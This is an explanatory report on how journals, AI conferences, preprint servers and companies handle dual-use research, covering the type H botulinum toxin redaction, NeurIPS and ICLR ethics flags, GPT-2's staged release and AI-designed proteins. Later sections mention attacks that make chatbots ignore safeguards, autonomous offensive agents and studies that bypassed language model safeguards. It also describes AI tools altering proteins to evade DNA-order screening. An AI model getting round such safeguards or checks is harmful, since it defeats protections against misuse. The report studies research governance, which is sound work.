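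The commentary published with the papers gave the impression that the US government had approved this arrangement. *Clarification Regarding Novel Clostridium botulinum Toxin* (Korch, 2014) corrected this on behalf of HHS. Officials had talked to Arnon about the work but had not read the manuscripts, had no power to approve them and had not recommended withholding the sequence. California's health department also admitted to wrongly telling reporters that federal agencies wanted the sequence withheld (NPR, *Who's Protecting Whom From Deadly Toxin*, 2014). David Hooper, one of the journal's editors, told NPR that the journal had taken no part in the talks with the government. The editors could have asked the officials directly before publishing.

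What federal officials wanted was the live bacterial strain, so that they could test it against the country's stockpiled antitoxin. They waited a long time for it:

- 2011: the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) first asks Arnon for the strain.
- May 2012: Arnon meets officials from several agencies, who ask for it again.
- October 2013: the journal publishes the two papers without the sequence.
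- January 2014: the CDC receives the strain.
- December 2014: scientists at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publish the sequence.
- June 2015: the CDC and the University of Wisconsin publish results showing that existing antitoxin works.

Other laboratories could not get the sequence either. Andreas Rummel, a toxin researcher in Hannover, asked for it repeatedly. He told NPR that Arnon had suggested he search online for Iran and botulinum toxin, apparently to explain why the sequence had to stay secret. Rummel said even part of it would have helped laboratories diagnose patients, and he doubted that the full sequence would enable anyone to make a weapon. Eric Johnson, who had studied the toxin for 30 years at the University of Wisconsin, complained in a letter to the journal that nobody could properly check whether type H was new. The editors replied that they had never meant to keep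 reputable scientists from the data and had expected Arnon's team to share it.

### What the secrecy cost

The CDC disproved the alarming claim soon after obtaining the strain. In the tests with the University of Wisconsin, type A antitoxin neutralised the new toxin, CIDRAP reported in 2015. The strain also produced the familiar type B toxin, so mice survived only if they received antitoxins against both. The standard treatment contains both antitoxins and protected the mice. Type H is a hybrid of two known toxins, types A and F, and the part that antitoxins recognise closely resembles type A.

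The FDA released the sequence before the CDC had formally published its results. FDA scientists already knew of the CDC's early findings, so the release more or less followed the original plan to wait for a treatment. The redaction lasted 14 months.

The delay in finding this out looks avoidable. The CDC had early results within 11 months of receiving the strain. If Arnon had handed it over after the meeting in May 2012, and the CDC had worked at the same speed, it would have had those results by about April 2013, six months before the papers came out. The journal might then have had no reason to withhold anything. When NPR asked the California department about this criticism for *Worries About Unusual Botulinum Toxin Prove Unfounded*, the department replied that it did not usually discover agents that mattered for national security and that, with no immediate threat, it had chosen to proceed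 carefully.

The critics have a stronger case against Arnon's refusal to share with other laboratories than against the journal's decision to omit the sequence. The CDC needed the bacteria to test the antitoxin, and printing the sequence would not have supplied them. It would have let laboratories such as Johnson's make and study the toxin, but it would also have let anyone else with the right skills make it. The editors believed that no treatment worked, and they could end a redaction at any time but could not take back a published sequence. Leaving it out was reasonable on the evidence they had, but they should have made publication conditional on Arnon's sharing the strain and the data with vetted laboratories.

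One of the journal's referees had advised waiting a year or two and then publishing everything. The referee agreed that the sequence was too risky to release immediately, but thought that a paper without it had little value for medicine or biodefence. Waiting would have avoided printing a claim that nobody could check, but it would have left doctors unaware of the toxin in the meantime. The sequence came out 14 months after the papers, so the referee's timetable would have been about right.

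Later research makes the original alarm look more reasonable. Azarnia Tehran and Pirazzini (2018) report in *Novel Botulinum Neurotoxins* that antitoxins neutralise the hybrid toxin between 20 and more than 500 times less efficiently than standard toxins, depending on the antitoxin. This may help explain the first result. Susan Maslanka, who led the CDC study, guessed that the California team had used an older military antitoxin that had lost some of its potency. A weakened antitoxin could easily fail against a toxin that takes far more antitoxin than usual to neutralise. The stockpiled treatment still worked in the CDC's tests, but presumably with a smaller margin than for the standard toxins.

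In a commentary summarised by CIDRAP, Paul Keim, a former chair of the NSABB, thought the journal's solution was effective because it warned people of the danger without giving attackers the means. But he would have shared the strain sooner and given other researchers the sequence under confidentiality agreements. Instead, other scientists had to sequence the strain again. For future cases, he suggested that a neutral third party could hold the data or that every redaction could have an expiry date. In this case, a third party would have taken the decision about sharing the data away from a scientist whose claim others wanted to test, and an expiry date would have guaranteed an eventual check.

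Arnon had reason to distrust informal sharing, since he worried that anyone could demand the sequence under California's public records law and that hackers might steal it. His team kept it off computer hard drives and deleted emails that might contain sensitive information. Public laboratories may struggle to keep such information secret, which is another argument for using a third party. Because the managed-access system that the NSABB had requested the year before did not exist, Arnon had to decide himself who could see the sequence.

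### Two rejections and one displacement

*Dual-Use Research of Concern (DURC) Review at American Society for Microbiology Journals* (Nightingale, 2015) describes two manuscripts that one journal rejected over dual-use concerns. The journal's editor had reported both cases at an NSABB meeting in 2008. The first manuscript dealt with how smallpox virus might escape the usual detection tests. The editor rejected it because the author would not change it enough, and another journal then published it. The second modelled airborne anthrax attacks. The editor explained the concerns to the author and rejected it. Nightingale does not say whether it was published elsewhere.

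The smallpox paper is the clearest known case of displacement: the first journal noticed the danger and acted on it, but the paper was still published elsewhere. Nightingale's brief account doesn't establish whether the second journal also noticed the danger, or whether the author had toned the paper down before submitting it there. A warning from the first editor might have been enough to prevent publication if the second journal had missed the danger, but would have made no difference if it had considered the risk and accepted it.

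Berns notes that nothing prevents other authors from doing the same. The Congressional Research Service adds that a foreign journal without security checks could legally publish work that American journals had rejected.

These rejections don't necessarily contradict the survey by Patrone, Resnik and Chin, in which none of 127 editors had refused a paper on biosecurity grounds alone. The editor with two rejections may not have been in the survey, or may have attributed the smallpox rejection to the author's refusal to revise. The survey is also weak evidence of what editors do when they meet a dangerous paper, because only 11 of the 127 had any experience of biosecurity review. Even if one in five editors with such experience had refused a paper, there would be about a 9% chance that none of the 11 had. Refusals are clearly rare, but the survey isn't enough to show that they almost never happen.

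The author's attitude seems to have mattered more than the journal's. The author proposed the only well-documented redaction to appear in print, and it ended when other scientists obtained the strain and sequenced it. In the smallpox case, the author wanted to publish and managed to do so. The table groups the cases by whether the information stayed restricted.

| Did it stay restricted? | Case | Who wanted restriction | How long it lasted | Known cost |
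|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never restricted | 1918 influenza (two papers) and smallpox genomes, 2005; anthrax vaccine, 2011 | Nobody, after NSABB review | – | Extra text and revisions |
| No, published in full | Milk-supply model, 2005 | HHS | About a month | More publicity for the scenario |
| No, published in full | H5N1 influenza (two papers), 2011–2012 | NSABB and HHS | About 4½ and 6 months from the announced advice | Late publication; the wider dispute led to a year's pause in related research |
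| No, others released the sequence | Type H toxin (two papers), 2013–2014 | The author, with the editors' agreement | 14 months | Other laboratories could not check the claim and had to repeat the sequencing |
| No, another journal published it | Smallpox detection, reported in 2008 | The first journal's editor | Not reported | Not reported |
| Not known | Anthrax attack model, reported in 2008 | The journal's editor | Not reported | Not reported |

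## What AI conferences and preprint servers screen for, and what follows a flag

An AI conference can reject a dangerous paper, but it can seldom keep the paper from the public. NeurIPS lets authors post their submissions online before review, and ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations, another of the largest) makes even rejected submissions public. Most ethics flags at NeurIPS concern problems other than misuse, such as biased data, missing consent or plagiarism. NeurIPS organisers have reported only a handful of rejections on ethical grounds since 2020.

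### The path of a flagged paper at NeurIPS

NeurIPS (2026) sets out the current procedure in a handbook for authors and reviewers:

1. Authors complete a checklist on matters such as reproducibility, research ethics and societal impact, and submit it with the paper.
2. Technical reviewers read the paper, between 29 May and 25 June under NeurIPS's 2026 reviewing guidelines. Any of them can flag it for a possible breach of the conference's Code of Ethics. So can the area chair, the researcher who oversees its review.
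3. Ethics reviewers comment on the flagged paper, mostly between 6 and 20 July according to NeurIPS's 2026 call for ethics reviewers.
4. The authors see the comments and can reply. The technical reviewers and the area chair take the comments into account.
5. The area chair and a senior area chair decide whether to accept the paper. In extreme cases the program chairs, who run the whole review, can reject it on ethical grounds however good the science is.

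Ethics reviewers cannot reject papers. Under NeurIPS's *2024 Ethics Reviewers Guidelines* (2024), they confirm or refute the concern that the technical reviewer raised, add any others they notice and suggest ways to reduce the risk. A paper does not have to resolve the risk completely. NeurIPS's *2023 Ethics Guidelines for Reviewers* (2023) left ethical rejections to the area chairs alone. Giving these decisions to the program chairs should make them more consistent, since the main track had 1,663 area chairs in 2025 and few of them would ever handle a serious case.

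NeurIPS describes ethics review as neither disciplinary nor punitive. When it has rejected papers on ethical grounds, it has given the authors guidance and invited them to revise and resubmit. Revision is a good remedy for a missing consent form, but a less good one for a method that is dangerous because it works, since the authors can't remove the danger without removing the result.

Under the Code of Ethics, authors should consider whether someone could use their technology to injure or kill people, and NeurIPS will not accept research whose "primary goal" is to make weapons more lethal. Authors should also include safeguards when they release high-risk models and report security flaws to the system's owner. But they should also provide enough information to reproduce their results, and the code has no rule for reviewers when this conflicts with preventing misuse, a problem the journal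 editors of 2003 also left unsolved.

*Dial E for Ethical Enforcement*, a governance proposal from March 2026, states that the major AI conferences "do not systematically assess dual-use risks or impose conditions on publication". The claim about assessment seems right, because a misuse check happens only if a technical reviewer thinks of it, but the claim about conditions is too strong, since NeurIPS and ICLR have both accepted papers conditionally. The proposal would have authors list foreseeable military uses and state conditions on how others may use the work. This might influence companies and universities, but a malicious actor would ignore it.

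### How ICLR sorts its flags

At ICLR, the program chairs see flagged papers before any ethics expert does. ICLR later explained that in 2023, five chairs went through 190 flagged papers and decided which to pass to an ethics committee. They handled plagiarism cases themselves and sent papers with possibly offensive language to the committee. Cases where authors had no legitimate right to their data went to senior organisers and the conference's lawyers.

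For models and methods that might have ethical biases, the chairs asked whether anyone had deployed the technology and whether it did immediate harm. If neither was true, they handled the paper themselves instead of referring it to the committee. This is a poor test for misuse, because the harm from a published attack method is done later, by someone else. A worrying security paper could still have reached the committee under a catch-all rule for difficult cases.

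The committee discussed at least 20 of the papers in detail. ICLR accepted five on condition that the authors dealt with the committee's concerns. It accepted the rest after clarification or rejected them on technical merit, so apparently it rejected none for ethical reasons. ICLR's 2026 guide for senior area chairs still directs organisers with ethics questions to the program chairs.

To save effort, ICLR in 2023 gave priority for ethics review to papers with an average score above 4.5 out of 10. Papers below that line got an ethics review only if the chairs were considering them for acceptance. This rule makes sense for protecting the conference's own programme, but it leaves a large gap in screening for hazards. A technically weak paper can contain a dangerous detail, and ICLR would reject it without anyone judging the danger.

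Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026) note in *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* that ICLR releases all submissions and reviews after its decisions, while NeurIPS and ICML release a rejected paper only if its authors agree. Rejection at ICLR therefore doesn't keep a paper from the public, and a review that explains in detail why the paper is dangerous becomes public too, which creates an attention hazard. NeurIPS does not publicly label flagged papers. If a paper is accepted there, its authors choose whether to publish the ethics review.

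### The yearly record

NeurIPS was strictest in its pilot year, 2020. The organisers sent ethics advisers 13 flagged papers, all with strong technical reviews. NeurIPS rejected four and accepted seven on condition that the authors revised their statement on broader impact or removed problematic datasets, according to Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues (2021), in *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements*. Prunkl and colleagues do not say what was wrong with the four rejected papers.

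The next year, ethics reviewers looked at flagged papers whether or not they were likely to be accepted, because the organisers wanted the process to be educational. The chairs rejected one of the 265 flagged papers on ethical grounds. Bengio and colleagues explain that the chairs thought its authors could not realistically make the required changes before the final deadline. The chairs conditionally accepted eight others, all of which eventually got in.

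| Year and track | Submissions | Flagged | Flag rate | Reported outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 9,467 | 13 sent to ethics advisers | – | 4 rejected, 7 conditionally accepted |
| 2021, main | 9,122 | 265 | 2.9% | 1 rejected on ethical grounds, 8 conditionally accepted |
| 2022, main | 10,411 | 419 (later restated as 362) | 4.0% (3.5%) | 103 had no apparent issue; decisions not given |
| 2022, datasets | 447 | 81 (later restated as 112) | 18% (25%) | 4 recommended for rejection or conditional acceptance |
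| 2023, both | 13,321 | 502 | 3.8% | Not given |
| 2024, both | 17,491 | 958 | 5.5% | Not given |
| 2025, main | 21,575 | Not given | – | Not given |

Papers that introduce datasets have a separate track, and reviewers flag them much more often. In 2022, 31 of the 81 flagged dataset papers had a confirmed issue, which the ethics chairs considered serious in 25 cases and severe in another four. Luccioni and colleagues do not report the track chairs' final decisions on those four.

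Later accounts give less detail. The 2024 figures come from a fact sheet by NeurIPS (2024). The equivalent fact sheet from NeurIPS (2025) gives the number of ethics reviewers, 641, but not the number of flags, and *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (NeurIPS, 2025) does not discuss ethics review. For 2026, the handbook and the call for reviewers describe the procedure without counts. Outsiders can therefore see that flags nearly doubled between 2023 and 2024, but not whether they led to anything.

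The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), which runs the main conferences on language technology, reported similar results for a related conference. ACL's *2024Q3 Reports* (2024) records 391 flagged papers. The ethics chairs identified 75 that needed a full ethics review, and the committee recommended rejecting four, or 1% of those flagged.

The number of rejections on ethical grounds may understate how much ethics influences decisions. The NeurIPS review form reserves its top two scores for papers with no unaddressed ethical considerations and lists such considerations as a possible reason for the lowest score. A reviewer with ethical concerns can therefore give a paper a low score, and if it is rejected, the organisers will count it as an ordinary rejection. In 2021 NeurIPS accepted 16% of flagged papers, compared with 25.6% of all papers. But the flagged papers included some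 badly presented ones that would have done poorly anyway.

### What the flags are about

NeurIPS published a breakdown of main-track flags by area for three years. A reviewer could name several areas for one paper, so the shares don't add up to 100%. The 2023 shares here are lower than those NeurIPS reported, because NeurIPS divided the 2023 counts by the 2022 total.

| Area named | 2021 (265 papers) | 2022 (362 papers) | 2023 (395 papers) |
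|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination, bias and fairness | 34 (13%) | 47 (13%) | 122 (31%) |
| Privacy and security | 51 (19%) | 63 (17%) | 91 (23%) |
| Data and algorithm evaluation | 22 (8%) | 35 (10%) | 83 (21%) |
| Inappropriate applications and impact | 52 (20%) | 47 (13%) | 76 (19%) |
| Research integrity | 47 (18%) | 56 (15%) | 63 (16%) |
| Responsible research practice | 30 (11%) | 30 (8%) | 61 (15%) |
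| Legal compliance | 28 (11%) | 17 (5%) | 39 (10%) |
| Breach of the Code of Ethics | – | – | 53 (13%) |
| "I don't know" or no area | – | 118 (33%) | – |

The table has no separate row for misuse. The two closest areas, "inappropriate applications" and "privacy and security", together account for at most 42% of the papers flagged in 2023 and at most 30% of those flagged in 2022. If most of the privacy and security flags were about personal data, roughly 10% to 25% of flagged papers raised a misuse concern, broadly defined to include surveillance and fake images. The share that concerned weapons or cyberattacks is unknown.

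Even so, AI reviewers flag a larger share of papers for how someone might use them than biology editors did. In 2023, NeurIPS reviewers flagged 76 papers for inappropriate applications, or about 62 in every 10,000 submissions. That is roughly 16 times the rate at which Nature's editors flagged papers. The comparison is loose because the NeurIPS category is much wider, but it suggests that AI conferences could find time to look at more misuse flags if reviewers knew to raise them.

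The only evidence for ICLR is a secondhand account of a 2025 town hall, in a forum post by root (2025), *ICLR 2025 Townhall*. The organisers had grouped that year's concerns. The largest group, with 38 cases, was about whether authors had a legal right to their data, and the misuse and privacy groups were also substantial. Reviewers had originally complained about, among other things, attack methods published without any defence, which are closer to what a hazard screen should look for. The organisers also noticed that language models had written some of the ethics reviews.

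### What authors change after a rejection

ICLR's openness allowed Nishi and colleagues to find out what happened to flagged papers after they left the conference. They collected 47,893 submissions and 185,194 reviews from 2021 to 2026, searched the reviews for ticked ethics boxes, and found 2,498 flagged papers, or 5.2% of submissions. The rate for 2022 to 2026 is slightly higher, because the 2021 data contained no public flags. The yearly number of flagged papers rose from 107 in 2022 to 1,100 in 2026. Of all the flagged papers, 1,857 were rejected or withdrawn.

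Authors often change a paper's title or coauthors before resubmitting it. The team therefore searched OpenAlex, an open index of scholarly works, using title variants, surnames and key terms from the abstracts. They found 6,618 candidates, kept the 601 best matches and read each alongside the original submission. They judged 446 to be resubmissions. For each one, they located the concern in the original review and compared the relevant parts of the two versions.

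| Change after the flag | Resubmissions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None that the team could see | 217 | 49% |
| Mainly wording | 153 | 34% |
| Procedures and methods | 57 | 13% |
| Mainly procedures | 14 | 3% |
| Mainly methods | 5 | 1% |

In 83% of cases, the authors did not address the concern or mainly changed the wording, for instance by discussing possible harms at greater length. In the other 17%, they changed the work itself by removing details that identified people, adding safety tests, obtaining consent, or restricting access to their data.

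The 17% figure covers only papers that reappeared. Nishi and colleagues note that they could not observe projects that authors had abandoned because of a flag, which would make flags look less effective than they are. They traced 446 of 1,857 papers, leaving 1,411 unaccounted for. If authors had dropped all of those because of the flag, flags would have changed or ended 80% of the projects. If all 1,411 had reappeared unchanged but the search had missed them, the figure would be 4%. Neither extreme is plausible, but the study's data don't narrow the range much.

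Some authors were also right to change nothing. If about 35% of the 446 flags were mistaken, as estimated earlier for NeurIPS in 2021, and no author changed the work in response to a mistaken flag, then 26% of the justified flags would have led to real changes. In many cases at NeurIPS, the ethics reviewers asked only for more discussion, so an author who changed the wording had done everything they asked. That isn't enough when the concern is misuse, because adding a paragraph about possible harms doesn't remove the dangerous details.

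However, authors might have made some of the changes without being flagged. The study has no comparison group of unflagged papers, and the team acknowledges that comparing two versions of a paper cannot show why something changed. They therefore read the full review histories of 25 papers, chosen to cover different outcomes. In six, the authors had already adopted the practice that seemed to be a response to the reviewer.

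In the review histories, authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then left those concessions out of the next version. Usually only one of the three to five reviewers had raised the ethical concern. Of 25 authors invited to an interview, three agreed. One said that peer reviews were "mostly to filter out papers", and another compared review to a coin flip. Three volunteers can't represent the field, but they describe a clear incentive to drop concessions. Authors know that the old committee no longer has power over them, and if the NeurIPS duplicate-review experiment is a guide, a new committee probably won't notice the old problem.

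Flags in this study covered every kind of ethical concern, and the team did not break down the results by type. Authors might take a warning about a cyberattack more seriously than a complaint about biased data. They might also resist the warning more, because the attack is often the paper's main result and removing it would leave nothing to publish.

### Carrying a flag to the next venue

Nishi and colleagues propose that authors who resubmit a flagged paper should confidentially tell the new venue what type of concern was raised and whether they changed the research or disputed the flag. An independent ethics reviewer would then assess the concern afresh, and the technical reviewers would not learn about the earlier verdict.

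This would address displacement, in which a paper rejected by one venue is published by another, as happened after a journal editor turned down the smallpox paper. It would also settle, at least for conferences, whether one venue should warn another, a question journal editors left open in 2011. A venue could check authors' disclosures about earlier submissions to ICLR, whose reviews are public. For papers previously submitted to NeurIPS or ICML, it would have to trust the authors unless the conferences agreed to share records. NeurIPS already reserves the right to give sister conferences the names of people who violate its code, so sharing flags would have some precedent.

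The extra work would be modest. If every flagged paper that ICLR rejected or that was withdrawn had been resubmitted elsewhere, the new venues would have had about 1,857 extra cases to review over five years. But a mistaken flag would follow authors from venue to venue, and an author with something to hide could submit to a venue outside the scheme. The team also proposes an ethics check before authors submit a full paper, when they can still change the experiments. This may be the better way to address misuse, as the Fink committee had concluded about biology, but conferences would have to review projects that may never become papers.

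### What preprint servers check

openRxiv, the organisation behind bioRxiv and its medical counterpart medRxiv, screens manuscripts before anyone can read them. Dedicated human experts check for possible DURC, including in computer-based work with biosecurity risks, according to openRxiv's *How we’re approaching AI at bioRxiv and medRxiv* (2026), published on 20 October. Software helps with screening in general, but staff make the decisions and authors can appeal. In some cases the staff decide that authors should share the research after peer review instead of as a preprint.

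openRxiv is a better place for a hazard screen than a conference, because the paper is not yet public and the experts examining it are looking for misuse. But it is hard to judge how well the screen works, because openRxiv does not say how many papers its experts examine or turn away. The experts may have missed some of the 232 posted preprints that Sharma and colleagues' language model flagged, or had good reason to let them through. Sending a paper to peer review first may delay publication by some months, but it relies on journals, most of which had no written policy on dual-use research when researchers last surveyed them.

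An author whom openRxiv rejects can try arXiv, which has a quantitative biology section and hosts most AI researchers' preprints. Moderators at arXiv check that a submission is on topic, in the right category and recognisably scholarly. They do not peer-review it or routinely assess whether someone could misuse it.

They are also short of time. Monthly submissions to arXiv roughly doubled in two years, reaching 40,363 in September 2026, and on 1 October arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month. arXiv's *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* describes the cap as a stopgap response to AI. Times Higher Education reported that submissions still rose to 42,152 in October. The cap is meant to reduce volume and would not stop a dangerous paper, since an author needs to post it only once.

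Screening every arXiv submission by hand would be expensive, but not unreasonably so. At five minutes a paper, October's submissions would take about 3,500 hours, or a month's work for 22 full-time people. If software selected 1% for experts to read at two hours each, five people could do the reading in a month. They would miss any dangerous papers the software didn't select, and arXiv would have to find experts in cyberattacks as well as biology.

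### When the preprint comes first

A conference can flag a paper weeks after it has been posted as a preprint. For ICLR 2026, authors submitted papers by 24 September 2025, saw their reviews on 11 November and were due a decision on 22 January. A preprint posted on the day of submission would have been public for 48 days before its authors learned of a flag and for 120 days before the decision. At NeurIPS in 2026, ethics review began 38 days after technical review did. By then anyone could have downloaded a posted preprint, and arXiv keeps earlier versions available even when an author withdraws a paper.

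NeurIPS makes it easy to post a preprint before review. Its paper template has a setting for preprints, and it promises not to reject a paper because a preprint exists. To keep review anonymous, it also tells technical reviewers not to look for preprints. A reviewer who flags a dangerous detail may therefore not know whether the paper is already online, in which case removing the detail would probably achieve little.

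The conferences' statistics don't show how often the preprint comes first. NeurIPS's 2025 fact sheet doesn't count submissions that were already public, and Nishi and colleagues don't report when the later versions they found first appeared. If half of the dangerous papers are online before a reviewer flags them, a perfect conference screen could hold back at most the other half, and a committee that finds one dangerous paper in eight could hold back about 6% of the total. If nine in ten are already online, the same committee could hold back about 1%. Researchers could look for the real share in the ICLR data, where the flagged papers are public, by comparing the date of each flag with the date of the first preprint.

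A late flag can still be useful when the most dangerous part is not in the paper. Authors may post a preprint but withhold the code or the trained model, and NeurIPS asks for public links to code only after it accepts a paper. The program chairs could then make acceptance conditional on safeguards for the release. They would have to stop asking for the full code in such cases, and the authors or their employer could still release the code or model themselves.

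## When AI researchers and companies withheld or delayed their own results

Researchers who produce a dangerous AI result are the people best placed to hold it back, because they can act before anyone else has seen it. They have done so only occasionally, and how long a result stayed secret has depended mainly on how many others were working on the same thing. OpenAI held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 for nine months in 2019, but more than five other groups had built their own copies within six months. A later delay in releasing work on AI-designed proteins did more good because it gave the companies that screen DNA orders time to fix a specific weakness in their screening.

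### How an AI paper can be dangerous

An AI paper may describe a method of misuse, such as a way to make a chatbot ignore its safeguards. It may come with a tool for breaking into computer systems or a biological design model that could help design a toxin as well as a medicine. Or it may simply make AI more capable.

Life-science reviewers can start from a list of dangerous pathogens and toxins, but AI has no close equivalent. In *Recognition Without Mitigation*, Happe and Cito (2026) discuss what they call autonomous offensive agents, programs in which a language model breaks into computer systems by itself. Whoever obtains such a program can aim it at a new target. It also becomes more dangerous each time someone connects it to a better language model, even if its code stays the same. A reviewer could be right to clear it in January and find by summer that it had become a serious threat.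 A list of worrying models would go out of date just as fast. A list of worrying outcomes, like the Fink committee's, would last longer, but a category such as "helps someone break into a computer" would also cover much ordinary security research.

Biological models are the closest fit for list-based screening, because their developers can at least name the pathogens whose data should stay out of training. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on genetic sequences, excluded viruses that infect humans from its training data. Other researchers later improved the model's predictions about those viruses by training it further, so the exclusion gave only partial protection.

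### GPT-2

When OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, it released only the smallest version, with 124 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), because it was worried about misuse. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November.

By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and Nvidia had trained a similar model more than five times as large. But for about six months, nobody publicly released a model of the size OpenAI was withholding, because the groups able to do so chose not to. Two other teams, one at the company Hugging Face and one at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, deliberately copied OpenAI's staged approach.

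Two master's students at Brown University, Gokaslan and Cohen, released their own copy of GPT-2 before OpenAI released the full model. In *OpenGPT-2*, they and their colleagues reported that the two students had no previous experience of language modelling. They adapted code written for Grover, a similar model, and estimated that the training used about $50,000 worth of cloud computing, which Google provided. They argued that OpenAI was wrong to rely on GPT-2 being hard to copy.

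The nine-month delay gave OpenAI's partners time to study the model and led to a better-informed decision, but it did not produce an adequate defence. When OpenAI released the full version, it reported that people rated the credibility of the model's text at 6.91 out of 10, barely above the 6.72 for the version already available. This made the company more willing to go ahead. It had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", though one partner had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda. OpenAI had also built a detector that recognised about 95% of the full model's text, but in August it had estimated that a detector in everyday use would probably need to be at least 99.9% accurate.

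Peter Eckersley, then research director of the Partnership on AI, told MIT Technology Review that the staged release was "a useful experiment". Vanya Cohen, one of the two Brown students, objected that withholding the model slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed copying. Cohen was clearly right that copying was easy, but the point about countermeasures is weaker, since OpenAI had the full model all along and still couldn't detect its text reliably.

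### The toxic-molecule demonstration

In 2021 a Swiss government laboratory invited Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small company that uses AI to look for drugs, to speak at a conference about how someone might misuse such technology. The company's scientists had never considered the question, although they had worked in the field for decades and had published models that predict toxicity. They tested the idea on their own software, which generated 40,000 molecules in less than six hours, including known chemical warfare agents.

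The scientists published the finding in 2022 but left out details of the approach, though the referees could see them. This probably gave only modest protection. The company acknowledged that its software resembled open-source tools and that it had used a public database, so a competent group could probably have worked out the rest from the general idea. A malicious group that did so would not announce it, so it is hard to know whether the omission made any difference. The danger was also partly hypothetical, because the scientists did not make any of the molecules or check whether anyone could.

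The case is better evidence of how researchers recognise hazards than of how they hide them. These specialists had done research on Ebola and nerve toxins, yet they did not think about weapons until outsiders asked them directly. This gives some support to venues that want to add a misuse question to their submission forms.

### Google DeepMind's publication delays

Companies also hold back papers for reasons that have nothing to do with misuse. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. Seven current and former DeepMind scientists told the newspaper that the stricter vetting was meant to protect the company's lead in AI, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* reports that management delayed some papers for up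 to six months and blocked others entirely. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* adds that the company had held back work showing Google's models performing poorly and work exposing weaknesses in OpenAI's.

All three accounts rely on the same newspaper investigation, but one former employee had already said something similar in public. Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher, left DeepMind in March 2025 after seven years at Google. In *Career Update*, Carlini (2025) wrote that getting papers approved had become considerably harder and that the only way to publish had been to push papers through regardless of the rules. Carlini gave no details of the disputes and was about to join a competitor, Anthropic.

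Safety can't explain why a company would suppress a paper about its own model's poor test results, since those results are no use to an attacker. The case is harder when a company studies weaknesses in OpenAI's models, because publishing an unfixed flaw could help attackers. It would be responsible to wait while OpenAI fixed it. After that, continued secrecy would mainly avoid a quarrel between OpenAI and the company that did the research, and it would stop other developers from checking their own models for the same flaw. A delay for safety should end when circumstances change, such as when a fix is released, whereas a delay for commercial reasons ends when the information has lost its value to competitors.

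A company could therefore block many papers without screening them for hazards. Even if DeepMind published the number of papers it withheld, outsiders could not estimate how many were dangerous without also knowing why they were withheld.

### The AI-designed proteins

Companies that make DNA to order screen their orders to keep people from buying the means to produce a toxin. In 2023 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, was working with Bruce Wittmann, also of Microsoft, and David Baker of the University of Washington on a case study for a workshop. They found that AI design tools could alter dangerous proteins so that the screening software missed nearly all of them. The Tech's *Preventing the next bioweapon* (2025) reports that a biosecurity official from the US National Security Council advised them at the workshop not to distribute the case study.

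The researchers kept the finding confidential and spent ten months working with the screening companies and others on a fix. They published in *Science* in October 2025, about two years after the project began. By then the improved software was in wide use and caught almost all of the sequences thought to be hazardous. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* compares this to how security researchers handle a "zero-day", a software flaw they keep quiet until a fix is available. Neither Microsoft nor The Tech mentions another group finding the same weakness during those two years.

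*Science* had rejected the first version of the paper because it was too vague for anyone to reproduce. The authors responded with a managed-access arrangement:

- A nonprofit, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), holds the data and code, divided into tiers by how hazardous they are.
- Researchers who want access state their identity, affiliation and purpose, and a committee of biosecurity experts decides.
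- Successful applicants sign an agreement that includes confidentiality terms.
- The material can become public when the risk has fallen, and another organisation can take over if IBBIS closes.
- An endowment from the authors pays for the arrangement indefinitely.

This arrangement supplies much of what the H5N1 and type H cases lacked, namely terms for ending the restriction and a third party to hold the data. But the authors wanted the restriction and could fund it. A university team without an endowment to offer would need someone else to pay. The arrangement also would not stop an author who wanted to publish everything.

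The withheld material may have been less dangerous than it first appeared. Nobody had made the altered proteins in a laboratory, so it was unclear how many would still be toxic. In *Experimental Evaluation of AI-Driven Protein Design Risks Using Safe Biological Proxies*, Ikonomova, Wittmann and colleagues (2025) used harmless proteins to test whether altered versions still worked, and concluded that current tools could not yet reliably rewrite a protein so that it both kept working and escaped detection. The delay was still reasonable, because nobody knew this in 2023 and the tools may improve.

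### How authors screen their own papers

Most researchers who write potentially dangerous AI papers have no endowment and no official advising them, and many don't mention the danger at all. Happe and Cito examined 54 papers from 2023 to 2026 that introduced offensive agents. *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (Lent, Galinkin and colleagues, 2025) examined 80 peer-reviewed papers from 2019 to 2024 on attacking or defending language-processing systems.

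| | Happe and Cito (54 papers) | Lent and colleagues (80 papers) |
|---|---|---|
| Discussed ethics | 68% | 49% |
| Mentioned dual use or misuse | 57% | 37% |
| Reported a concrete countermeasure | 15% | Not measured |
| Released working code | 39% (50% including prompts for attacks) | 64% |
| Reported telling a company about a flaw before publication | 1 paper | None |

Of 54 papers on offensive AI agents, about 91% described measures to keep the agent from doing damage during the experiment, such as running it on isolated machines, but only four said that the researchers had withheld or restricted their code for security reasons. In nine papers, the researchers deliberately bypassed a language model's safeguards, and none of the nine reported telling the model's developer. Only two papers pointed out that future language models would make the agent easier to abuse.

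Authors who mentioned dual use were no more likely to withhold their code or prompts. They released them with 19 of 31 papers (61%), compared with 8 of the 23 papers that didn't mention dual use (35%). The gap could be chance, since one at least this large would occur about one time in ten if there were no connection. But it doesn't support the idea that raising awareness leads to restraint.

Lent and colleagues found that authors disagree about whether their work can cause harm. Some wrote that their research carried no risk, and one paper called misuse of its defence impossible. Another warned that attackers could study its defence to get around it. The lack of reports to companies is partly excusable, because many of the papers described attacks on old models or on models the authors had trained themselves.

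Both studies could count only what authors reported. Some of the 23 papers on offensive agents that did not mention whether code was available may have had authors who withheld it for safety. Neither study could include work that researchers decided not to publish, which would be the strongest form of self-screening.

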